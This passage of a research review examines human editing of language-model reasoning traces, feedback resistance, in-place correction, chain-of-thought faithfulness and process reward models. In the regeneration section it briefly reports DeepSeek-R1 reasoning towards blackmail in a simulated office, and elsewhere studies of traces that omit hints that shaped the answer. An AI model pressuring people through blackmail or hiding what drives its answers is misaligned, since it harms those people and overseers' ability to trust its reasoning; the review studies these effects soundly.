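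The editors were apparently 24 people from one university with backgrounds in computing or related fields. Pather and colleagues divided them between Vis-CoT and comparison groups but don't report the size of each group, how many problems each person worked on, or any test of statistical significance. They say they used the official GSM8K test set, which has 1,319 problems. At their reported average of 285 seconds per task, one pass through it would take participants about 104 hours in total. The researchers may have used a sample, but they don't give its size.

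They also don't report how the participants would have scored without the model. Computing students can solve most primary-school maths problems, so the 91.7% score may largely reflect their own ability. The worked example also suggests this. The model is asked how many legs the animals on a farm have. It correctly reaches 98 but then adds two for the farmer, and the user deletes the last two steps. The edited trace already contains the right answer, as in Cai and colleagues' examples.

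The StrategyQA result would be important if it could be reproduced, because Vis-CoT gained nearly 15 points on a dataset where Cai and colleagues found a gain of less than one. Some difference is plausible, since Vis-CoT users could make as many changes as they liked and added facts from their own knowledge. But the paper shows signs of careless preparation, which make its numbers hard to trust. Its reference list credits *Tree of Thoughts*, a well-known paper on reasoning, to several people who didn't write it, and the text cites largely unrelated work on facial expressions and Wi-Fi sensing. It would be unwise to quote the 24 points as an established effect until someone repeats the experiment.

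### Experiments with newer models

Older models such as GPT-3 and Llama 2 made plenty of easy mistakes for people to fix. By 2026, even a mid-sized open model made far fewer. Schröppel's *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B, which solves about 95% of GSM8K. To give participants mistakes to correct, Schröppel had each of them check four solutions, two right and two wrong. If a participant thought a solution was wrong, they wrote feedback at the faulty step, and the model kept the earlier steps and rewrote the rest.

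The participants had to decide for themselves which solutions were wrong, and 43 of the 80 never correctly identified one. Among the other 37, feedback led to a right answer 60% of the time for the 24 who saw an ordinary trace, and 36% of the time for the 13 who saw a trace the model had divided into labelled, self-contained steps. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and with groups this small the percentages are rough. Participants still rated the structured traces as more useful and easier to use. Schröppel doesn't report how often feedback turned a right answer into a wrong one, so the net effect on accuracy is unknown.

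The results look better when people start from answers already known to be wrong. In one part of *Deep Interaction* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), university students edited reasoning traces for 200 hard science and maths problems that a model had failed. The number solved rose from 10 after one round of editing to 58 after two, 112 after three and 172 after four. A solution passed only if both its reasoning and its final answer were correct, a stricter standard than Cai and colleagues used.

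That is 86% of the problems in the end, but only 5% after the first round, so people had to keep correcting. None of the answers were right to begin with, so the corrections could not make a right answer wrong, and there was no comparison with letting the model try four more times without corrections. Zhou and colleagues also warn that a model made to follow edits closely may adopt a user's wrong correction and go on to justify it, which makes the user the source of the hallucination.

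### Nobody counted the false claims

None of these studies measured whether editing reduces the rate of false factual claims.

| Study | Final answers | Correctness of steps | Rate of false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | yes | no | no |
| Delafor and colleagues | no results | no results | no results |
| Pang and colleagues | no | no | no |
| Pather and colleagues | yes | only as part of the pass mark, on two datasets | no |
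| Schröppel | only after a person caught an error | no | no |
| Zhou and colleagues | yes | only as part of the pass mark | no |

Final-answer accuracy is a poor substitute for counting the false statements in the reasoning. In the oaks example, the person improved the answer by adding the correct subtraction but left GPT-3's false sentence in place, so the edited trace states both that there are 47 more oaks than willows and that there are 11 more. On StrategyQA, someone may remove a false fact from a trace whose yes-or-no answer was already right, and accuracy won't change. It is unknown whether Cai and colleagues' editors removed many false statements from the StrategyQA traces.

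A fair test would count the false claims in the text the model writes after a correction and compare that with the number it would have made without the correction. The count would leave out the person's own sentences, because replacing 1887 with 1889 in the Eiffel Tower trace removes a false claim by definition.

Tools that could help count hallucinations in reasoning traces are starting to appear. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) built a system that splits a trace into sentences, checks factual claims against web searches, tests inferences with a logic solver, and flags premise errors and inference errors separately. They designed it for diagnosing errors "instead of error correction", and evaluated it partly through interviews with 16 users. It would need adjusting to count hallucinations, because it marks a claim as a factual error whenever its sources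 conflict or it finds no sources, so it would count a true but obscure statement as false.

*Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) proposes a better test of editing itself. It would compare a new workspace with ordinary editable reasoning, using the same model and the same amount of generated text. Participants would have to revise an early assumption that later answers have already reused, so they couldn't succeed just by writing in the last line. The researchers also plan to report overall accuracy and how often people accept wrong advice and reject right advice.

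## Is it better to edit the faulty step or to tell the model about it?

Most people who spot a mistake in a model's reasoning will point it out in the conversation, and this often works, but not always. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared revisions that models wrote with and without a user's feedback. On 1,000 samples of naturally occurring data, a large model fixed the problem 89% of the time with the feedback and 70% without it. For a small model, the figures were 53% and 26%.

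### Ten attempts with near-ideal advice

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, tested whether poor feedback explains such failures by making the feedback as good as they could. A solver model attempts a problem. If its answer is wrong, GPT-4.1 mini is given the correct answer, plus a full worked solution if the dataset has one, and writes advice on what went wrong without revealing the answer. The solver then tries again, up to ten times, with all its earlier attempts and all the advice in its context. The solvers were three of Meta's Llama models and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without its extended reasoning.

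Accuracy usually rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. On every task it stayed below the target, which is the accuracy a solver would reach if it used all the feedback successfully. The best models ended 15% to 25% below the target on AIME, a mathematics competition, and 3% to 8% below it on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. No model got above 20% when multiplying five-digit numbers by the rules of base 16.

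OpenAI's o4-mini then sorted the problems that Claude 3.7 still got wrong at the end by cause. Depending on the task, it attributed 63% to 100% of them to the solver failing to follow good advice, and up to 31% to bad advice. Two people who labelled a sample of the errors agreed with o4-mini 96% of the time. But the first category includes cases where the solver couldn't carry out the advice as well as cases where it ignored the advice.

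On questions of fact, the ban on giving away the answer also makes the test artificial. In one example from Jiang and colleagues, the question is which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, and Llama 4 Scout answers wheat. The advice is to work out which crop came first, but it doesn't include the crop's name, and Scout answers wheat again. Jiang and colleagues classify this as resistance to feedback, but a person who knew the answer would have named the crop. In Polat and colleagues' chemistry experiment, where the software supplied the correct value, models fixed most of the flagged errors.

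Jiang and colleagues ruled out several explanations for the resistance. It was not consistently related to how familiar a question's subject was, measured by Wikipedia page views, and was little related to the number of reasoning steps a problem needed. Different models also got stuck on different questions. When the researchers asked the models whether they understood the feedback, more than 95% of the replies were yes, so a model's claim to understand a correction means very little.

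In the published version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues report that confidence predicts resistance to feedback, though an earlier version of the abstract lists overconfidence among the causes ruled out. They sampled fifty answers to each question and computed their entropy, the measure of disagreement that Cai and colleagues used to choose traces for people to check. When nearly all fifty answers agreed, feedback fixed almost none of the errors, and when they varied widely, it fixed 40% to 80%. However, they sampled the answers with the feedback already in the prompt, so low entropy may partly measure the resistance itself. If the pattern holds, feedback is least likely to fix the confident errors that Cai and colleagues' filter tends to miss.

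### Cutting the mistake out

When someone corrects a model in conversation, the faulty reasoning stays in the context. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *In-Place Feedback* that this is part of why such corrections can fail. They describe three kinds of failure: the model repeats the mistake, fixes it but makes new ones later, or gets something wrong that it had right before.

In-place feedback is a form of trace edit. The user rewrites the wrong words inside the model's response, deletes only what depends on them, and has the model continue from there. In the Eiffel Tower trace with the false date, the user has to delete the subtraction and the answer but can keep the year of Victoria's death, which doesn't depend on when the tower was finished. This keeps the context short, whereas each round of a conversation adds another objection and another full response.

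To compare the two methods on thousands of responses, Choi and colleagues used GPT-5-mini in place of people. On most tests, GPT-5-mini had the right answer when it wrote a comment on the earliest serious error, and software removed anything that revealed the answer. In the conversation condition, the model received the comment as a message. In the editing condition, GPT-5-mini also turned the comment into an edit and deleted the text that might depend on the edited passage. The table gives accuracy, in per cent, for two small open models after ten responses (the original and nine revisions). MATH-hard is a set of 500 difficult maths problems, and the version of GPQA used here has 126 questions without answer options.

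| Model and test | First response | Conversation | Edit sent as a message | Edit in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-hard | 55.0 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 92.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 10.3 | 46.0 | 61.1 | 69.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B, MATH-hard | 49.2 | 82.8 | 84.6 | 87.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B, GPQA | 5.6 | 27.0 | 51.6 | 53.2 |

The column headed "Edit sent as a message" separates the effect of putting the correction in the right place from the effect of continuing in a clean context. In that condition, the model received the same kind of edited response, but as a new message with the whole conversation still in its context. Any gain over ordinary conversation therefore comes from where the correction is placed, and any further gain from in-place editing comes from the clean context. On GPQA, placement accounted for 15 of Qwen's 23 extra points and nearly all of Gemma's 26. On MATH-hard, Qwen's whole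 gain came from the clean context.

In the conversation, though, Qwen has to work out the corrected line from a comment, whereas in the editing conditions GPT-5-mini, a much stronger model, writes it. Some of the gain on GPQA therefore probably reflects GPT-5-mini's knowledge of science. The gain from editing is also large on the 2025 AIME, where Qwen solved one of the 30 problems unaided, three after conversation and fourteen after editing. The effect of a clean context, about 2 to 8 points, doesn't have this complication because GPT-5-mini writes the line in both editing conditions.

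Editing worked better than conversation, but the content of the feedback mattered more than the method. When the comments identified the error but not how to fix it, Qwen's final score on GPQA fell from 69.1% to 23.0% with editing and from 46.0% to 15.9% in conversation.

The advantage of editing over conversation was also smaller for larger models. After five responses, Gemma 3 27B scored 92.4% on MATH-hard with editing and 91.0% with conversation. On GPQA, it scored 58.7% with editing and 51.6% with conversation. Llama 3.1 70B did slightly better with conversation on one version of a logic-puzzle test, at 49.2% against 47.5%. Choi and colleagues attribute the smaller advantage to larger models having less room to improve and being better at following instructions. They couldn't test commercial models, because most providers don't let users resume generation from an edited response. None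 of their five models is a reasoning model either, so the size of the advantage for the strongest current models is unknown.

### What happens to the rest of the answer

Accuracy alone doesn't show which of the three failures editing prevents. To find out, Choi and colleagues used ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles in which written clues determine each resident's name, drink, hobby and so on. The answer is a grid, so software can check every cell before and after a correction. They defined three measures:

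- **Correct content kept** is the share of right cells that are still right in the next response.
- **Feedback accepted** is the share of cells named in the feedback that become right.
- **Correction extended** is the share of wrong cells that the feedback didn't mention but that become right anyway.

In conversation, the three smaller models kept more than 90% of their correct cells throughout, but they accepted less of the feedback as the conversation went on, and the share of unmentioned errors they fixed eventually fell below 10%. With editing, these models fixed more of the unmentioned errors in every round and accepted more of the feedback in later rounds. The larger models also fixed more of the unmentioned errors with editing, but they generally kept less of their correct content than in conversation.

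The researchers also tested the effect of older messages by having the models rewrite their responses with only the puzzle, the latest response and the latest feedback in the context. Without the older messages, the models kept less of what was right, but Gemma and Llama fixed more errors that the feedback hadn't mentioned. Choi and colleagues suggest that a long history leads models to copy more, which preserves both right and wrong content.

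A ZebraLogic puzzle contains all the information needed to solve it, so the model can use one corrected cell to infer others. Facts are often not connected in this way. If a trace contains two unrelated false dates, correcting one doesn't help the model correct the other.

### Turning an edit into a new prompt

Zhou and colleagues found a problem with continuing directly from an edited trace. If most of the text is unchanged, the model may produce the same wrong ending again. Their system, Deep Interaction, instead turns the edit into a new prompt. The user edits the trace as they would a document with tracked changes. Software compares the two versions and divides the text into three parts:

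| Part of the trace | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Before the edit | Removes filler and masks the numbers |
| The edit | Marks it for emphasis |
| After the edit | Deletes it, apart from any section headings |

Another language model then condenses the result into a short hint, and the main model solves the problem again using the question and the hint. Masking the numbers is meant to stop the main model from copying its old calculation. Because the method only needs a new prompt, it also works with commercial models that can't resume from an edited response.

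In one physics example, two connected objects weigh 10 and 6 newtons, and the model wrongly assumes that the forces on them balance. The user writes that the heavier object pulls the lighter one, that both have the same acceleration, and that the net force is 4 newtons. The final hint describes the net force as "the difference" instead of giving the number. The model then works out the rest and solves the problem.

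The condensing step is meant to help the model use the user's correction, but it can distort that correction. Zhou and colleagues checked 617 rewritten prompts and found that 87.2% faithfully preserved the correction. Corrections succeeded in 89.0% of those cases and in 69.6% of the others.

The main test used STEM20K, a set of 20,000 difficult questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. The model got both the reasoning and the answer right on 54.15% of the questions at the first attempt. Allowing one correction raised this to 65.18% with dialogue and 74.89% with Deep Interaction, so dialogue fixed 24% of the failures and Deep Interaction fixed 45%. An "expert mode", in which the user could also do part of the calculation, reached 82.36%.

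Zhou and colleagues also report how often a correction made the targeted step come out right:

| Subject | Dialogue | Deep Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 55.18% | 72.20% |
| Physics | 50.15% | 67.37% |
| Chemistry | 48.62% | 71.17% |
| Biology | 45.41% | 62.57% |

These rates are higher than the shares of failures fixed, partly because a model can accept a correction to one step and still reach a wrong answer.

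Neither method helped much with errors that came from misreading an image. These errors are hallucinations because the picture doesn't support the model's description. The user can correct the description, but the model then processes the same picture again and may misread it again.

Deep Interaction had only a small advantage over dialogue for small models. On Gaokao-MM, a set of Chinese university-entrance questions with images, one correction brought a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to 41.8% with Deep Interaction and 40.6% with dialogue. For the 72-billion-parameter version, the figures were 69.7% and 65.5%. The advantage was larger for the larger model, the opposite of the trend Choi and colleagues found, perhaps because a condensed hint leaves more of the work to the model than an edited response does. Deep Interaction was also only slightly better than another editing method, Pang and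 colleagues' Interactive Reasoning, with 96.8% against 96.1% after five rounds. Editing may therefore matter more than how the software processes the edit.

### Reviewers that know the answer

Nearly all the feedback in these experiments came from software that had access to the right answer. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, Choi and colleagues used GPT-5-mini and a logic solver, and Zhou and colleagues mostly used a simulated reviewer called QAgent. A real user has to notice an error before correcting it, and more than half of Schröppel's participants never correctly identified a wrong solution. The comparisons therefore show how well a model uses a correction, but not how often a person would supply a good one.

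GPT-5-mini was also an unreliable editor. Choi and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge its edits to Gemma's MATH-hard solutions, and Claude rated only 40.6% as appropriate. Another 33.4% applied only part of the feedback, and 18.2% deleted sound reasoning. Choi and colleagues expect human experts to edit better, which would make their results an underestimate. That is plausible for an expert who has already found the error. Someone with less knowledge and no answer key could do worse, because they might change a step that was right.

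Zhou and colleagues compared QAgent with university students on the 200 failed problems that the students edited. Within four rounds, QAgent got the model to solve 150 of them, while the students got it to solve 172, so the simulation was, if anything, less effective. QAgent's totals after each round were 0, 50, 100 and 150, a strangely regular pattern that Zhou and colleagues don't explain.

Zhou and colleagues print a dialogue in which feedback improves the answer but adds a false claim. The question is about two power sources and a graph of voltage against current, on which a steeper line means a higher internal resistance. The model misreads which line is steeper and picks the wrong option. After feedback suggesting that it check the lines, it misreads them again. The next piece of feedback contains a false rule, that a steeper line means a *lower* resistance. The model adopts this rule,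 which cancels out its misreading, and picks the right option. This would count as a success if only the final answer were scored, although the model's reasoning now contains two errors instead of one. When Zhou and colleagues solved the same problem by editing, the final trace contained the correct reading of the lines.

In Choi and colleagues' user study, fifteen people who had each written at least one paper in English refined Gemma 3 27B's summaries of papers they knew well. They used conversation, in-place editing and a free mixture of the two, then rated each method from 1 to 10 on five questions. They rated editing above conversation on all five, with the largest difference on fatigue. One participant complained of fatigue when "the model repeats the same mistake after correction". The mixture scored highest, and participants described using conversation to restructure a summary and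 editing to fix details. Some found editing less useful when they didn't know how to fix the problem themselves.

The five questions covered satisfaction, fatigue, and how well the model applied, preserved and extended participants' corrections. None counted errors, although the participants could have measured hallucination directly by checking every claim in a summary against a paper they knew. The study also tested editing on finished summaries, not reasoning traces.

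### Scoring over many rounds

All three experiments count a problem as solved if the model gets it right in any round, so accuracy can't fall, however bad the feedback is. This sets *h*, the share of right answers that review spoils, to zero in the formula for the net effect of review. Zhou and colleagues scored even more leniently, running each test twice and counting a problem as passed if either run succeeded.

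Repeated attempts raise scores even without useful feedback. A model with a 20% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. Ten random guesses at a question with four options have a 94% chance of including the right one. Real models gain less because their attempts aren't independent. Jiang and colleagues found that the models tended to stick to one or two options even after being told those were wrong. Still, Llama 4 Maverick reached about 86% on multiple-choice GPQA when the only feedback was that its answer was wrong, and detailed advice added about 11 points.

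On ZebraLogic, the feedback gradually revealed the solution. Each round gave the correct value for up to four cells, so nine rounds could cover all 36 cells of the largest puzzles. Qwen2.5-7B solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles at first, and after nine rounds it had solved 92.2% with editing and 69.0% with conversation. Surprisingly, conversation still failed on nearly a third of the puzzles even with this help, but the 92.2% is weak evidence of how well the model reasons from a correction.

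Repeated rounds of correction also widen the gap between methods. If one method fixes 10% of the remaining errors in each round and another fixes 15%, the second has fixed 5 percentage points more of the original errors after one round and about 15 more after nine. For the two small models in Choi and colleagues' main comparison, editing was 2 to 8 points ahead after one correction and 5 to 26 points ahead after nine. Someone who corrects a model once and then relies on its answer can expect the smaller gain, minus whatever they lose by editing correct steps.

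## Why does a corrected step sometimes fail to change the answer?

A model can accept a correction to its reasoning and still give a wrong answer. In *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) inserted true statements into faulty traces and had a model continue from there. The model accepted 71.83% of the edits, but only 22.5% of the hallucinated outcomes became correct. An accepted edit meets only one of the four conditions for a successful correction, which is that the model uses the replacement. The steps that follow must also be sound.

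### Questions about internet standards

Lu and colleagues based their questions on Requests for Comments (RFCs), the numbered documents that specify how internet protocols work. A reviewer can check any claim about an RFC against its text. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the questions and answered each one five times, under human supervision.

The researchers distinguish two kinds of hallucination. In Type I, "seen but unlearned", the fact was in the training data but the model did not learn it. The Type I questions are simple look-ups, such as when an RFC came out or which later RFC replaced it. Of 702 questions, the researchers kept the 439 for which R1 gave consistent answers and got at least four of the five wrong. They assume the facts were in R1's training data, which DeepSeek has not published.

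In Type II, "unseen or incorrect", the question contains three false statements. The researchers kept 484 of 863 such questions, where at least four of R1's five answers failed to correct all three statements. One question is why certain network nodes must validate UDP checksums to prevent "HMAC spoofing". An HMAC is a code, computed with a secret key, that reveals tampering, while a checksum mainly catches accidental damage. The RFC does not link the two. R1's output included the point that the HMAC should already provide authentication and the question of why the checksum would matter, but its conclusion was still that the RFC "likely mandates" the check.

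### Where the edits went

For the editing experiment, the researchers chose 40 hallucinated traces and 30 correct ones. OpenAI's o3 located the first false statement in each hallucinated trace, and people verified the location. Then o3 wrote a correction in the style of the trace, with phrases such as "Hmm...". The researchers tested a correction before, at and after the first false statement. Each time, they deleted the rest of the trace and had a model continue from the correction.

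That model was R1-14B, which is much smaller than R1 and which DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. Three edits to each of 40 traces and one edit to each of the 30 correct traces gave 150 results. Two experts reviewed each result, and a third settled any remaining disagreements.

The reviewers counted an edit as accepted if the correction appeared word for word in the revised trace or the model had clearly worked it in. They counted a hallucination as persisting if the new answer contained any factual error. Recovery was therefore much harder than acceptance, since an edit that removed four of an answer's five false statements would still have counted as a failure.

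The two headline percentages may also have different denominators. The 22.5% matches 27 of the 120 edits to hallucinated traces, but 71.83% isn't a whole number of edits out of either 120 or 40. Yu and colleagues warn that the published totals don't establish what share of accepted edits led to a correct answer. Even if both percentages describe the same 120 edits, that share could be anywhere from 0% to 31% (22.5 divided by 71.83), because some or all of the correct answers may have followed rejected edits.

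PaperNotes' *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, an automated summary of the study, lists the results by position:

| Inserted text | Edits accepted | Answers with a factual error afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Correction before the first false statement | 83.5% | 77.5% |
| Correction at the first false statement | 65% | 70% |
| Correction after the first false statement | 65% | 85% |
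| False statement in a correct trace | 53.3% | 20% |

The acceptance figures need caution because they average 71.17% for the three corrections, not 71.83%, and 40 traces cannot produce a rate of 83.5%. The last column is more trustworthy because its first three figures correspond to 31, 28 and 34 traces out of 40, and together they give exactly the 22.5% recovery rate that Lu and colleagues report.

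Lu and colleagues conclude that earlier edits have more influence on the reasoning. Earlier edits may be accepted more often, but corrections before the first false statement fixed 9 answers, corrections at that statement fixed 12, and corrections after it fixed only 6. The three-answer gap between the first two positions is weak evidence that either is better.

### Errors inserted into correct traces

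The researchers also wrote a false statement for each of the 30 correct traces and inserted it early in the trace. According to PaperNotes' figures, the model accepted 16 of these errors, and 6 of the 30 answers were wrong. Lu and colleagues describe one case in which the model built on the false statement and carried it into the answer, another in which it accepted the statement but dropped it a few steps later, and a third in which it rejected the statement immediately.

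One inserted sentence therefore changed the outcome about a fifth of the time in either direction, with 22.5% of corrections fixing a wrong answer and 20% of errors making a right answer wrong. The comparison is rough because R1 had answered the control questions correctly five times out of five, so its answers there were more stable to begin with. Lu and colleagues call the resistance to correction "chain disloyalty", but a model that changed its answer after every edit would also adopt every mistake a reviewer made.

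The researchers don't report how often R1-14B would have reached a correct answer from the same point with no correction inserted, so some of the 27 recovered answers might have been right anyway. The smaller model may also have introduced false statements that R1 would have avoided, which would make the recovery rate too low.

### Why accepted corrections still fail

Lu and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that in most of the unsuccessful cases the model rejected the edit and then introduced new errors. If the two headline percentages cover the same edits, the model rejected about 28% of them and 77.5% of the answers remained wrong, so rejection could explain at most 36% of the failures.

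A simpler explanation is that the traces contained many false statements and each edit corrected only one. Type I traces had an average of 6.7 false claims and Type II traces had 7.0, compared with 0.25 in traces for the control questions. In one published example, the model follows the correction and drops a later false claim, but another false claim remains and the answer is only partly better.

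A corrected step may also fail to change the answer because the trace states the same false claim elsewhere. Type II traces stated each important false claim 2.06 times on average, compared with 1.42 times for Type I traces and 1.31 for control traces, so Type II differs from the controls much more than Type I does. Repetition matters only if the repeated text is still in the context. A correction at or before the first false statement deletes that statement and everything after it, but a later correction leaves the statement in place, which may be why later corrections did worst. In Type II, the false claims are also in the question, which edits to the trace don't change.

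Even after all the faulty text is removed, the model may repeat the falsehood because its parameters haven't changed. The Type I results fit this explanation. The researchers selected questions that R1 consistently got wrong and found that edits to Type I traces were accepted less often and left more errors than edits to Type II traces. A gap in the model's knowledge seems harder to correct than a false premise in the question.

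On average, a trace adopted 0.76 of the three false statements in a Type II question and contained another 5.25 false claims that came from the model. Lu and colleagues found cases in which R1 identified the question as wrong but still generated made-up facts that supported it.

Polat and colleagues' chemistry corrections succeeded far more often, but those corrections gave the model the exact value it had to report. Correcting one sentence about a protocol leaves much more for the model to fill in.

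Lu and colleagues favour a different explanation, which they call prompt-aligned bias. They propose that when a model re-examines a claim, its confidence depends partly on evidence and partly on how closely the claim matches the question. In their notation,

Δconf = α·*f* + (1 − α)·*g*

where *f* is the feedback from the reasoning itself, *g* grows with the claim's similarity to the question, and α sets the balance between them. If *g* has enough weight, a false claim can gain confidence each time the model reconsiders it. The researchers did not measure these quantities, however. They acknowledge that their conclusions about confidence come from reading traces and not from numerical estimates.

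The main evidence is that R1 corrected all three false statements in all five answers for only 92 of the 863 questions, or 10.66%. This is a very strict test, since a model that independently corrected each statement 86% of the time would pass on only about 10% of questions (0.86¹⁵ ≈ 0.10). Even in the Type II traces, which the researchers selected because the answers failed, R1 corrected or rejected 74% of the false statements it was given.

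The bias also can't explain the Type I failures, because those questions contained no false statements. Yu and colleagues rate the evidence that models favour relevance over support as limited or mixed. They suggest testing for this preference with matched wording, so that researchers can vary a claim's relevance separately from how well the evidence supports it.

When a model re-examines its reasoning, it may change less than its wording suggests. Lu and colleagues counted 9.3 explicit reflections in the average Type I trace and 4.4 in the control traces, and they argue that reflection amplifies errors. But the Type I questions ask for dates and document numbers while the control questions ask "why", so the type of question could account for some of the difference. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) review research on reflection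 and reach the milder conclusion that reflection while answering mostly confirms what the model has already written and rarely changes the final output. If so, a model that writes "wait" after a correction may be no more likely to use the correction.

### Does the answer depend on the trace at all?

The remaining possibility is that the answer never depended on the corrected step. This is a question of trace faithfulness, and researchers can't settle it by reading the trace. As Yu and colleagues point out, researchers have to change the trace and see whether the answer changes.

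One way to test whether the answer depends on the trace is to cut the trace short. Software stops the model after *k* steps, prompts it for an answer, and compares that answer with the one the model gives after the full trace. Repeating this over many questions gives the share of answers that match at each value of *k*. If nearly all of them match at *k* = 0, before the model has written anything, the trace has little effect on the answer. For the Eiffel Tower question, a model that answers 14 with no trace may well still answer 14 after someone corrects the date in step 1.

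A researcher can also test whether the answer depends on a step by planting a mistake in it. Suppose a correct trace gives 1889 as the year the tower was finished, and the researcher replaces it with 1887 and has the model continue. If the answer depends on that step and the model doesn't notice the error, the answer should change from 12 to 14.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) used both methods in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, an early study from Anthropic. They also tried paraphrasing the traces or replacing them with meaningless filler. How much the answers depended on the trace varied greatly across eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems. Larger models generally relied less on their written reasoning, perhaps because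 they could answer more of the questions without it.

The results of planting a mistake are harder to interpret for reasoning models. If the answer doesn't change, the model may have ignored the trace, or it may have found and repaired the mistake, as the models in von Recum and colleagues' experiments often did. Of the 16 errors that Lu and colleagues inserted and the model accepted, at least 10 left the answer correct. Some of those answers may not have depended on the false statement, and in other cases the model may have dropped the statement later.

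Edits to hallucinated traces usually changed the answer. PaperNotes lists changes in at least 90% of cases at every position, so in most of the failures the answer did change somewhat. But the reviewers counted any difference in content or conclusion as a change, and a smaller model continuing from the middle of a trace would probably produce some differences even without a correction. Lu and colleagues also apparently found that the edited trace supported the answer in 80% of Type I cases but only 48% of Type II cases, so correcting the visible reasoning in a Type II case could still produce an answer that contradicts it.

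In a third test, researchers add a hint to the question and check whether the trace mentions it. Cornish and Rogers (2025), in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1’s Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested R1 on 445 logic puzzles. Its traces mentioned a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases but mentioned fewer than 2% of helpful hints. If a hint affects the answer but is missing from the trace, a reviewer has no step to correct.

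A correction may also fail because the corrected step had little influence on the answer. Hu and colleagues describe research in which sentences that set out a plan or deal with uncertainty influenced the final answer most. A reviewer who corrects a false fact may therefore leave the more influential sentences unchanged. Yu and colleagues add that behavioural tests are worse at detecting unfaithful traces when the answer is wrong than when it is right, and wrong answers are the ones a reviewer wants to change.

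### Inserting a sentence or regenerating the passage

Lu and colleagues inserted text that R1 had not written, which researchers call "off-policy" because the model was unlikely to produce it. The alternative is to delete the faulty passage and have the model write it again until the fault disappears, which produces "on-policy" text.

Inserting a correction can supply a fact the model lacks, but the new sentence may fit poorly with what the model would otherwise write, so the model may contradict it or return to its earlier reasoning. Writing the correction in R1's tone, as o3 did, may reduce this problem, but Lu and colleagues did not compare this with a plainly worded correction.

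Regeneration keeps the text close to the model's usual output, but it can only produce what the model already tends to write. If a model repeats a false date with probability *r* on each independent attempt, it needs 1/(1 − *r*) attempts on average to write something else. With *r* = 0.8, that is five attempts, and there is a 17% chance that the first eight all contain the false date. An attempt that avoids this date may still give another wrong one. The same limitation applied to Tyen and colleagues' procedure, which made PaLM 2 rewrite the faulty step without giving it a replacement.

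In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) compared inserting edits into a model's reasoning with resampling, which means generating many continuations and selecting those with the desired property. On decision-making tasks, the edits had small and unstable effects compared with resampling. Deleted ideas often came back later in the trace, so to measure the effect of removing one, the researchers had to resample whenever similar content reappeared. An edit that deletes a false claim once could therefore fail to change the answer because the claim returns later.

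Regeneration doesn't always work better, though. When DeepSeek-R1 is already reasoning towards an unwanted action, such as blackmail in a simulated office, a new sample often expresses the same intention in different words. In such cases, inserted sentences can change the outcome more often than regeneration. These comparisons concern decisions and behaviour, not facts, so they don't show which method would remove more hallucinations. If a fact is missing, the person has to supply it. Software could then generate several continuations and keep one that uses the fact in the model's own words, provided the model produces such a continuation often enough.

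### When the trace is hidden

Both methods require a person to see the trace, change it and have the model continue from the changed text. Many commercial services don't allow all of this. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it showed users a summary instead of the raw trace. Anthropic displayed the trace of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, then began summarising the longer traces of its Claude 4 models in May. Yu and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to August 2026, report that practice still varies.

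A summary of a reasoning trace is a separate text, so correcting a date in the summary leaves the date in the original trace unchanged. The person can send the correction as a new message, but models can also fail to act on feedback given in conversation. Even a complete trace may be read-only, which is why Choi and colleagues could not test in-place editing on commercial models. People who run an open-weight model such as R1 can edit the trace directly because they control all the text in the model's context.

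Yu and colleagues describe a model that was asked for the remainder when 1024 × 1047 × 1050 × 1053 is divided by 33. It answered 27 instead of 3. In the full trace, the model gave the remainder of 1024 as 29 instead of 1, made three more such mistakes, and used the wrong numbers in later products. Without the trace, a reviewer cannot see where to restart the calculation or which other numbers to check.

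A reviewer who sees only the answer, or a summary that mentions only modular arithmetic and the result 27, can't see any of those mistakes. The reviewer can still do the calculation independently, get 3 and reject the answer, but can't repair the step that caused the error. Yu and colleagues consider it an open question how much knowing the error's location helps in practice, and they propose comparing, on the same cases, that information with a simple warning that the answer is wrong.

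## How are human judgements of steps used in training, and what do they achieve?

Editing a trace or objecting to one of its steps helps with a single answer, but developers can also train on step labels, which can improve answers that nobody has checked. In 2022 and 2023, researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI used human step labels to train software that picks out sound solutions to maths problems. Since then, developers have automated most of the labelling, and much of the training of reasoning models uses only final answers.

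### From step labels to a score

A model writes many solutions, and people then label the steps in them. In OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), people labelled steps as positive, neutral or negative. A positive step is correct and moves the solution forward, a neutral step is correct and reasonable but makes no progress, and every other step is negative. People stopped labelling a solution at its first negative step.

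Developers then use the labels to train a process reward model, which is usually an adapted language model. It processes the question and the steps so far, and outputs *r*ₜ, the estimated probability that step *t* is right. Training adjusts its parameters to reduce

loss = −Σ [*y*ₜ ln *r*ₜ + (1 − *y*ₜ) ln(1 − *r*ₜ)]

where *y*ₜ is 1 if people marked the step as right and 0 if they marked it as wrong. Giving a wrong step a probability of 0.95 adds 3.0 to the loss, and giving it 0.5 adds only 0.7, so confident mistakes cost the most. An outcome reward model can use the same formula, but every step in a solution gets the same label, which depends on whether the final answer was right.

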